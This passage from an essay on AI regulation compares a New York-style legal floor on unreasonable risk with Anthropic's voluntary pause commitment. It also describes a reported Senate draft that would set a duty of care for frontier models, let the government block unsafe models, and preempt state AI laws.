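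A floor like New York's might have preserved much of the protection in Anthropic's pause commitment. Anthropic could have removed the promise from its policy, but deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk would still have been unlawful. Anthropic could have argued that the risk was reasonable because less careful companies would otherwise take the lead. The state could have contested that argument in court, whereas Anthropic could revise its voluntary policy without a court's approval.

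Congress has since returned to debating floors. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care for the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text by 14 September and were still discussing how much power the government would have. A duty to pursue a goal could be weaker than New York's original ban, because a developer might satisfy it by making a serious effort and then release a model that was still too dangerous. The draft would also override state AI laws. Developers could then be subject to a federal floor but no longer required by state law to comply with their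 own frameworks, unless Congress added a similar requirement.
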